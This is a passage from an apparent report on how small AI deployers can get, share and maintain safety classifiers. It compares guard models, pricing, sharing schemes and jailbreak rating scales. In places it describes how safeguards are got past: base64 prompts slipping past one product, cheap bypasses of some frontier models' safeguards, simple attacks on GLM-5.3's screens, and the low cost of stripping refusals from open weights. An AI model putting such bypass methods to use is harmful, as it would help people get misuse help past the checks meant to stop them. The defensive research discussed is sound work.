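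A provider sees far more attacks than any one of its customers does, which is the best argument for hosting. Under the earlier assumptions about a rare new attack method, a provider that could study the traffic of 1,000 small companies would collect ten examples of the method in three days, while each company alone would need years. The provider could then fix its classifier once and protect all of them, including those the attacker hadn't reached yet.

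For a small company, this advantage probably outweighs the risk of a shared failure, as long as the provider studies its traffic and ships fixes. A customer can check this by sending the latest published attacks to the service each month and recording how long each one keeps working. Within half a year, it will know whether it is getting those fixes.

### Charging for blocked requests

When a classifier stops a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic charges the customer for some kinds of block but not others, according to its *Refusals and fallback* as of September 2026.

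| Reason for the block | Does the customer pay? |
|---|---|
| Biological harm | Yes |
| Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
| Asking Claude to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| Cyber harm | No |
| Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does so only in categories where it measures few false positives, and says the list may change as false-positive rates change. If a classifier stops a reply partway, however, the customer pays for the request and the text already sent, in any category. If the request then goes to a weaker model, the customer also pays for that model's attempt.

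The charge is small for an attacker who writes short prompts. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a blocked request of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents. If Anthropic had charged that much for each of the 198,000 attempts against the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, the attackers would have paid about $800 in total. With prompts of 20,000 tokens, they would have paid about $40,000, so the charge mainly discourages attacks that rely on very long prompts.

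Charging for blocked requests also gives Anthropic less reason to fix wrong blocks, since it no longer loses the sale or runs its classifier unpaid. A biologist with a legitimate question then pays for an empty reply. Limiting the charges to categories with few false positives reduces this problem, but Anthropic measures the false positive rates itself and doesn't give them on its billing page. Two of the three charged categories protect Anthropic's business at least as much as the public, because they stop customers from using Claude to help build rival models or from copying its reasoning.

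Anthropic doesn't charge for requests that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block, so it bears part of the cost of their wide safety margin and has a financial reason to narrow it.

Google may have moved in the same direction. In a post on its developer forum, *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a user complains that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts without charge, while the newer model writes a refusal that Google bills for. This is one user's account, and it includes a guess at how the refusals work.

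### OpenAI's free image classifier

For some harms, a small company has no realistic alternative to a hosted service. Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess in most countries, so a company can't collect examples to train a classifier. OpenAI could train one because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of such material, helped it use access-controlled data from past cases.

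OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the classifier on 16 November 2026. It looks for previously unidentified abuse images, which tools that match uploads against lists of known images can't find. OpenAI's general moderation endpoint doesn't do this, because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says the endpoint is no substitute for a dedicated tool.

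The classifier is free, but organisations have to apply to use it. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (ROOST, 2026) explains that applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free software can handle both steps, but applicants have to supply the reviewers. At the budget's prices, reviewing 1,000 flagged images a month would cost between $8,000 and $99,000 a year. The conditions make sense, since a flag helps a child only if someone acts on it, but they may prevent the smallest companies from using the classifier.

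The new classifier should reduce this work. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, another early partner, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These rates depend on how common abuse is among a company's images, so a new customer's figures will probably differ.

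OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points to a serious weakness in the card's results. The classifier caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed abusive images in this group two and a half to four times as often.

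If thousands of companies adopt the classifier, they will all have the same gap, but they will at least know about it and can send more borderline images to reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether a competing tool does better.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective was free for about a decade and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times and Vox Media both built it into their comment systems. Perspective's peak traffic would have cost $75,000 a day at Amazon's current price, or about $27 million a year, if every comment had been under 1,000 characters.

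Jigsaw is shutting down its moderation service. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help customers move to another one. Jigsaw attributes the decision to its own new priorities and to falling demand for a standalone tool as AI has improved. Users had little say because they had no contract to renew and paid no fees that Jigsaw would lose.

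Each website that replaces Perspective has to choose and test a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from another classifier won't mean the same thing. Researchers lose more, because nobody will be able to repeat a study that relied on Perspective's scores. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so others will be able to compare new tools with Perspective, but only on that text.

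Some Perspective API users are moving to another free service. Vettly, which sells moderation tools, offers them a replacement that runs on OpenAI's free endpoint (*Perspective API shutting down in 2026*). In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, people recommend a general language model instead. One user had relied on Perspective as their community's only tool against toxic posts.

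A website that switches to OpenAI's endpoint could face the same problem again if OpenAI's priorities change. It can prepare by keeping its own labelled test set and running it through a second service once or twice a year. If the first service closes, or an update makes it much worse, the website will already have a tested threshold for the second.

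## Sharing guard models and attack reports

A small company that doesn't want to depend on one provider can use the guard models and review software that several companies make available to anyone. Some also publish written policies. Reports of new attacks are harder to get, because the largest laboratories mostly keep them private or share them with each other. A small company can therefore start with a good classifier for very little money, but it still has to find out for itself what the classifier misses.

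### Open guard models after release

Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released guard models that anyone can download, and so have smaller companies. Zentropi, which makes content-labelling software, publishes a family of models called CoPE. The moderation company Musubi publishes PolicyLM, and Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. The table gives the dates of the main versions only.

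| Guard model | Versions | Longest gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | December 2023, April 2024, July 2024, April 2025 | 9 months |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | July 2024, March 2025 | 8 months |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | October 2024, December 2024, February 2025, August 2025 | 6 months |
| CoPE (Zentropi) | Around the end of 2024, by August 2026, October 2026 | Probably over a year |
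| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | September 2025 | One version |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | October 2025 | One version |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | August 2026 | One version |
| PolicyLM (Musubi) | An undated first version, October 2026 | Unknown |

Developers replace their guard models, but attacks change faster. At Sangfor's rate of 90 new threats a year, about 68 would appear in the nine months between the third and fourth versions of Llama Guard. Over a similar period, the classifier that Piet and colleagues left unchanged went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to 5.5%.

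New versions often add features. Llama Guard 4 can check images as well as text. But ShieldGemma 2 checks only images, so companies using the text version gained nothing from it. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a model that can answer many policy questions in a single pass. Newer models may also be better at catching recent attacks, but a company has to test them to find out.

An upgrade can also require better hardware. *CoPE* (2025) presents a model with nine billion parameters that runs without a high-end graphics processor. For a later version, *CoPE-B-A4B*, Zentropi recommends a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. A company that upgrades also has to choose a new threshold and repeat any training of its own. For example, a small LoRA update made for Llama Guard 3 won't work with Llama Guard 4, because the two models have different structures.

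Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, as ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* points out about gpt-oss-safeguard. Users of Perspective API, a hosted service, did not have that protection. But a company that downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 and has only edited its policy since then is still using a classifier trained on data from before that date.

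### ROOST and its model community

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that gives away moderation software. It launched in February 2025, and its partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and several foundations. McKay, in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, puts its funding at $27 million, which ROOST planned to spend over about four years, or less than $7 million a year. The frontier laboratory in the yearly budget spends at least four times that on fixed costs.

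ROOST's best-known tool is Coop, which people use to review flagged posts. It began as a commercial product called Cove. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), donors paid for ROOST to buy Cove's technology in July 2025. ROOST then spent months rebuilding it so that other organisations could run it themselves. The first version came out in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. More than 50 people have contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews.

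The ROOST Model Community collects open guard models and connects their users with the developers through online meetings every two weeks. Developers can use feedback from these meetings to improve their models. ROOST defines an open safety model by its price, its purpose and whether it can run on any platform, but not by how often its developer updates it.

Members also share "policy packs", examples of well-written policies. These save a company some of the work of writing its own, but a policy that works on one model may fail on another. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak says Shieldstral does better with detailed policies than with short ones. He also warns that a model can do well on a benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to match the benchmark's rules, then fail when a company's rules differ.

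In October 2026 ROOST and Musubi held a workshop on this problem. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) invited people to bring one set of rules and three to five examples and try them on several open models. That many examples can expose an obvious misunderstanding but are too few to measure accuracy, because a model that gets all five right could still be wrong 45% of the time.

### Choosing and combining open models

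ROOST and Musubi also published a guide that month, *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, which Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) summarise in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. The guide's first half advises companies to compare models on accuracy under their own policy, cost at their scale, speed, and how easily they can change the model's rules. The second half covers routing, which includes setting thresholds and deciding when a small model should pass a case to a larger one. Musubi helped write the guide and makes one of the models, so readers have reason to test its advice on their own traffic.

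A company can estimate the cost of a shared model from public prices. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists hosted access at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. Suppose that each check reads a 2,000-token exchange and a 500-token policy, then writes 200 tokens of reasoning. The 200 is a guess. One check costs

2,500 × $0.075 ÷ 1,000,000 + 200 × $0.30 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.00025.

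The fine-tuner's ten million requests would cost about $2,500 a year, compared with $12,000 for Amazon's filters. The mid-sized company would pay about $250,000 for a billion requests instead of $1.2 million. If a smaller model sent only 10% of those billion requests to the larger model, the larger model would cost about $25,000.

The compute needed can also depend on the number of rules. Shieldstral answers one yes-or-no question at a time, so checking ten rules takes ten passes. With its three billion parameters, ten passes over a 2,000-token exchange take about 120 trillion operations. PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories in one pass, so it needs about 8.5 trillion operations for the same exchange, even with a 500-token policy added. It is fast enough for live chat. Separate passes may still be worth the extra compute on difficult policies, since gpt-oss-safeguard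 identified the broken rules more accurately in SafePyramid when it checked each rule separately.

### What $260 a month pays for

Kyodo is a messaging platform whose users have sent more than 700 million messages in two years. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), it runs Coop for $260 a month with a team of six reviewers, and saves 60% compared with other products. In less than two weeks, Kyodo sent 19 reports of child exploitation to NCMEC. ROOST says these cases would otherwise have gone undetected.

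The $260 covers only servers and databases, not the six reviewers, who handled about 5,600 cases in one week. If each worked 40 hours that week, they spent about two and a half minutes on each case. At the Philippine agency rates of $8 to $14 an hour, six full-time reviewers would cost $100,000 to $175,000 a year, while Coop costs $3,120. Kyodo hasn't said what it pays them or whether they work full time.

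Engineers' time is also missing. Kyodo struggled to install Coop because the documentation was incomplete. People from the ROOST community helped it find the errors, and Kyodo did not pay for their time.

Coop isn't a classifier, so Kyodo sends its content to OpenAI's free moderation endpoint. OpenAI pays to keep the detection current and decides when to change it. ROOST has made the review software cheap, but Kyodo still needs a separate way to measure what the endpoint misses.

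### Sharing among the largest companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, which excludes nearly every small deployer.

Outsiders can read the Frontier Model Forum's public reports. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards members use or study and the known limits of each. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers how members set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. These reports can help a small company design its safeguards, but they aren't a source of recent attacks for testing them.

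The three leading laboratories are also working more closely together. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three plan to start their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

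### The jailbreak severity scale

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic drafted a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
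| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs a lot of skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

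Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the rating needs updating as other tools improve.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system with similar criteria in November 2026. Both systems resemble CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also considers what AI companies could learn from EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. A small company with time to fix one jailbreak a month needs such an estimate as much as a severity rating.

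Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks is public, so small deployers can use it, but they gain little from it. It covers only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that helps someone run a romance scam gets no rating. Many jailbreaks of a small, older model would score zero because attackers already have better tools. And a company can't train a classifier on ratings unless it also gets the attacks themselves.

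### Where a small company can get attacks

Anyone can submit attacks to a jailbreak benchmark run by MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI. Gray Swan, a security start-up, collects attacks in public competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations and gives results for 78 models. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them. A small company can use the results to choose a model, but it can't run the prompts through its own classifier.

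Researchers also have few ways to report a jailbreak to a laboratory. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, says OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete reporting routes. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers. He says laboratories still dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act. If a well-connected tester can't rely on a response, a small company with the same weakness is unlikely to hear about it.

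### Two older sharing schemes

Online platforms have shared fingerprints of terrorist images and videos since 2017 through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, which a platform can use to find copies without receiving the original. Large technology companies have provided most of the forum's funding, and smaller members get the fingerprints if they meet conditions such as publishing transparency reports.

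Small platforms can now use shared fingerprints without building their own system, because Coop connects to fingerprint databases from several organisations, including the Technology Coalition and Tech Against Terrorism.

One wrong entry in a fingerprint database can cause many wrong removals. Meta once added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to its internal database of banned images, and its system removed copies automatically. In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board reported that 215 people had appealed and 98% had won. A database used by many companies would have spread the mistake further.

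Fingerprints also wouldn't work well for jailbreaks. A copied image usually stays recognisable, but a jailbreak prompt changes with each harmful request a user inserts into the template, and people can reword the template too.

VirusTotal, which Google bought in 2012, is a closer comparison. Anyone can upload a suspicious file for free, and dozens of antivirus programs check it. Security companies get the samples and each other's verdicts, which help them update their own products. Some companies used the verdicts without contributing any, so in 2016 VirusTotal required antivirus companies that wanted them to add their own scanners to the public service.

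Antivirus companies have spread errors by copying one another's verdicts. In 2010 Kaspersky labelled ten harmless files as malicious and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. Companies that pool jailbreak reports should therefore share the prompt and the model's reply as well as the verdict, so that each recipient can check the verdict before training on it.

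### Who has a reason to pay

The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) analyses this kind of problem, in which each party chooses how much to spend on a shared system's safety and some may leave the work to others. The result depends on how their efforts combine. One party's work can protect everyone if safety depends on the best effort, but one careless party can undo the others' work if safety depends on the weakest.

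Finding an attack is mostly a matter of best effort, since one good report can protect every company that receives it. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars gives a chance of

1 − e^(−*x*)

of finding a serious attack before criminals use it. Finding it first is worth $20 million to a laboratory and $20,000 to each of 1,000 small companies. The laboratory does best by choosing the *x* that maximises

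20 × (1 − e^(−*x*)) − *x*,

which gives *x* = ln 20, or about $3 million, and a 95% chance of success. A small company's first dollar would earn it only two cents, so it spends nothing.

If they all split the cost, finding the attack would be worth $40 million to the group, which would spend about $3.7 million (ln 40) and have a 97.5% chance of success. Free riding doubles the chance of missing the attack, from 2.5% to 5%. The small companies still do very well, but they get nothing if the laboratory keeps its report to itself.

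Total effort also matters, because different people find different attacks. 0DIN's researchers had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 that the public didn't know about, and a single laboratory may not have found them all.

Public safety can depend on the least protected model, because an attacker blocked by one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's tests, under the same conditions, of whether four frontier models could be made to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to bypass them. Bypassing those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. Once an attacker can get the same help from a less protected model for that price, spending more on safeguards for the other two does little to stop them.

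In Varian's analysis, the party that would gain least from each dollar spent on safety sets the level of safety in this situation. In the example above, that party is a small company, which spends nothing. The laboratory would do more for the public by paying for the small company's safeguards than by improving its own.

This applies only if the small company's model can do the same harm. A small model that can't help with a biological weapon doesn't give attackers a way around Fable 5's safeguards, although it may write a convincing scam. Sharing also doesn't stop attackers who download an open-weight model and run it without a classifier.

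FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up of defences that other developers already use. Such a standard would push the weakest frontier laboratories to do more. A small company would also need the tools and attack reports to meet it.

### Risks of sharing

A sharing group could require every member to contribute, as VirusTotal does. This would discourage free riding by companies that have something to offer, but the fine-tuner would have little to report, because it sees about one example a year of a rare new attack method. If its users agree, it could instead contribute harmless requests that the shared classifier wrongly blocks. Every deployer has some of these requests, and the laboratories don't see the traffic they come from.

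**Leaks.** A detailed jailbreak report also tells an attacker what to type. Suppose that each member of a group has a 0.1% chance of leaking its reports in a year. With ten members, the chance of at least one leak is about 1%. With 1,000 members, it is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A group open to small companies should therefore expect leaks. It can hold a report back until the most capable models have a fix, or share it only with members whose models it affects. For the most dangerous attacks, a laboratory could send members a retrained guard model instead of the prompts. At the yearly budget's prices, training a small update for a popular guard model would take about an hour and cost roughly $3 in computing, although checking and testing the update would cost far more. Keeping a technique secret also keeps its discoverability score low on Anthropic's scale.

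**Attackers with the weights.** Anyone can download an open guard model and try thousands of rewordings without anyone seeing the failed attempts. A company can make this harder by training its own copy further, keeping its threshold secret or adding a second classifier. In Leong's tests, a second classifier often disagreed with the first on attacks the first had missed. A second classifier helps less if the attacker knows which two models the company uses. Attackers can also test a hosted service, but its owner can watch for them.

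Sharing safety information can raise competition law concerns because rivals that meet to discuss safety could also agree on prices or on which customers to refuse. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from properly sharing technical information about cyber threats. A jailbreak report is similar, although the agencies were writing about threats to computer networks. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing only technical details and having lawyers set the rules.

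A standards body run by three large laboratories could adopt rules that its founders already meet and small rivals can't afford, such as round-the-clock staffing. The founders might sincerely believe such rules were necessary. It would be harder for the body to exclude competitors if it published draft rules, gave small companies a vote and based its requirements on what a model can do.

Companies also disagree about what to block. A forum for cancer patients and a children's game need different rules about discussing drugs, and a shared classifier with fixed categories would suit one better than the other. Policy-following models largely solve this by letting each company supply its own rules, though with some loss of accuracy. Shared attack examples also need to work under different policies. If a report records the request, the reply and the harm someone could do with the reply, each company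 can decide whether its own policy allows the exchange.

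## Whether small deployers and fine-tuners fall behind

No published study appears to follow small companies' classifiers for a year and compare them with a frontier laboratory's. The closest evidence comes from tests of commercial products, experiments with probes and government tests of open-weight models. Most of it suggests that small deployers start with weaker protection and have more trouble maintaining it. How much harm follows depends on what their models can do and whether attackers look for them.

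### Products a small company can buy

A company that buys a specialised classifier may get less protection than it would by asking a general language model a simple question. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes BELLS, a test of five products that screen chatbot prompts: Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, Prompt Guard and NeMo. General models from several companies did better than all five products when told to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The best of the five, NeMo, relies on a general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

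BELLS has 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised as jailbreaks. Its weights amount to a score of

0.25 × *J* + 0.25 × *D* + 0.5 × (1 − *f*),

where *J* is the share of disguised harmful prompts that a product catches, *D* is the share of plain harmful prompts it catches, and *f* is its false positive rate on plain harmless prompts. A product that flags nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that flags everything.

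Several products reacted more to the form of a prompt than to its subject. They flagged jailbreak templates even when the request inside them was for a hot chocolate recipe, but often passed a plain question about making a bomb. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plain prompts in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but missed every prompt written in base64, a standard text encoding that any programmer can use.

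CeSIA did most of this testing in January and February 2025, so the products may have improved. Some of them were built mainly to detect jailbreaks and did badly at detecting harmful subjects. A small company may not notice the difference between these two tasks when it buys a product.

Specialised classifiers can outperform general models. Anthropic's trained classifiers, for example, blocked more jailbreaks than a larger general model given written instructions. But a small company can't easily pay for the training data and testing those classifiers required, and a classifier sold as a product may not have had comparable training and testing.

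A company with no classifier could have its own model classify each request before answering. CeSIA found that models often answered questions they had classified as harmful, so acting on those classifications would have blocked some requests that the models answered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classification and behaviour disagreed on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. This method may not work on every open-weight model, because the Llama models that CeSIA tried failed to answer the classification question so often that the researchers couldn't use the results.

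### Probes on a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuners have an additional problem, because each training run changes the internal activity that a probe reads. Sahoo and colleagues simulated such a change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each comment inside a model, then added noise to the embeddings without retraining the classifier. A shift they describe as about one degree cut its ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%.

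ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs that match a toxic comment with a harmless one, so the ROC-AUC is 75%. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%.

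The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. A deployer that monitored only confidence would have seen a modest drop while the classifier's accuracy was near chance.

The simulated shifts don't closely resemble real fine-tuning, and at least one of them was much larger than a degree. In the main version, the formula adds random noise of size 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, while the whole embedding has length 1. The total length of the noise is about

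0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6.

Random noise in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original embedding, so the angle between the old and new embeddings is about arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. An angle of one degree is consistent with a second version, which moves every embedding by 0.02 in the same direction. But moving every embedding the same way should change every comment's score by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost intact, so the reported collapse under large shifts of this kind is hard to explain.

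Fine-tuning also changes a model in a structured way that random noise doesn't imitate. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that they don't know how large real shifts are. Shire and Kim tested probes on actual updated models and found that the probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before and mostly needed a new threshold. Their result is the better guide to what a fine-tuner should expect from a modest training run.

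Sahoo and colleagues also report that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% harder to separate in a model trained to follow instructions than in a base model. The instruction-trained model had four billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so the difference may have come from size rather than instruction training.

Still, the simulation shows that a probe can fail without its confidence falling much. A fine-tuner should therefore test the probe on labelled prompts after each training run, or use a classifier that reads only text.

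### Which open-weight models come with a classifier

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many open-weight models come with a safety classifier, or how many companies that host them provide one. The closest thing is a survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In October 2025 they chose the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released a language model that year, and searched the documentation of each one's most popular model family for five kinds of safeguard.

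| Safeguard | Model families whose documents mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful training data | 6 |
| Testing whether fine-tuning can undo the safeguards | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, so these figures measure disclosure rather than use. The survey leaves out content filters because anyone who downloads a model can switch them off.

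At least four of the ten organisations, Alibaba, Google, IBM and OpenAI, also publish guard models. But a guard model is usually a separate download, and the deployer has to choose it, connect it and set a threshold. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the 2024 Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, notes that developers often struggle to find a classifier that fits their needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites releasing a safety classifier alongside the weights as an example of best practice.

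For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran three Chinese open-weight models on its own servers with no added classifier, only the safeguards trained into them. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit as an agent, because nothing in the tasks sounded malicious. A separate classifier that monitored the model's actions might have stopped some of that work.

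CAISI didn't test the models through Z.ai's own service or other hosts, and warns that results there could differ. A small company that rents an open-weight model from a host therefore can't learn from this assessment whether the host screens requests, but it can find out by sending the host a few known harmful requests.

Z.ai did more for its next model, GLM-5.3, adding systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen. They also report that critics doubted these safeguards would hold once people could download and alter the model. Anthropic tested the safeguards, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai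 and opposes this kind of release, but the gap is too wide for bias alone to explain.

### A classifier protects a service

Better funding for classifiers would not prevent misuse of downloaded models. A classifier protects only the service that runs it, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier, however accurate. Casper and colleagues call such filters valuable to release with a model but trivial for its users to disable.

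The developer can't correct this later, because nobody can recall weights after their release (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Removing the refusals trained into a model is also cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

Hardware costs still keep some people on hosted services. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each one takes half a byte, the weights alone fill 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $2.95 an hour per processor, renting them costs about $53 an hour, or nearly $1,300 a day. An organised criminal group can afford that, but a teenager writing scam messages will probably use a hosted service, where a classifier can stop them.

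Publishing a safety classifier alongside a model's weights helps honest deployers most. They don't have to choose one themselves and are less likely to launch without one, but they still have to maintain it. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running the model themselves take on logging, monitoring, red teaming and policy enforcement.

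### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also try to leave dangerous abilities out of the model. The developer pays for this once, and everyone who downloads the model benefits. This approach needs much less upkeep, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before releasing the weights in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

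The cut doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try again. If a second attempt were independent of the first, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%.

In practice, retries help less than this, because a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again. One extra attempt could still recover much of what Moonshot removed.

The reduction may have been small because Moonshot made it late in training. Maier writes that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the stage after the long initial training. K3.1 Pro therefore probably kept whatever the base model had learned about hacking. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it, which is an argument for filtering the data at the beginning.

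Early filtering has worked better for biology. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. In one, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training but also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. Hacking may be harder to filter because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, and a developer that removed all of it would have a worse programming model to sell.

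A developer also can't adjust filtering after release. If it removed something by mistake or missed something it should have removed, it has to train another model, while people keep using the old one. An attacker can fine-tune the missing material back in, and Casper and colleagues expect enough fine-tuning to undo any safeguard. A model that can search the web may look up some of what it lacks.

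An imperfect filter in the base model may be more useful to a two-person team that fine-tunes models than a classifier the team can't afford to update. The filter costs the team nothing and works when nobody is monitoring it. But it doesn't prevent misuse that takes no specialised knowledge, such as romance scams.

### Where attackers go

Attackers have a reason to prefer a poorly guarded service, but only if its model can do what they want. The number of useful results they can expect from *n* attempts is

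*n* × *q* × *s*,

where *q* is the chance that a request gets past the safeguards and *s* is the chance that the model then does the task. Suppose a laboratory's safeguards let through 1% of harmful requests and its model succeeds at half of them. An attacker gets five useful results from 1,000 attempts. If a small service lets through 50% and its weaker model succeeds at 5%, the attacker gets 25. If the weaker model can't do the task at all, the attacker gets none and has to go back to the laboratory's model.

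In the summer of 2026, *s* was still low for the hardest cyberattacks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Based on results like these, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm over open-weight models may be greater than the threat.

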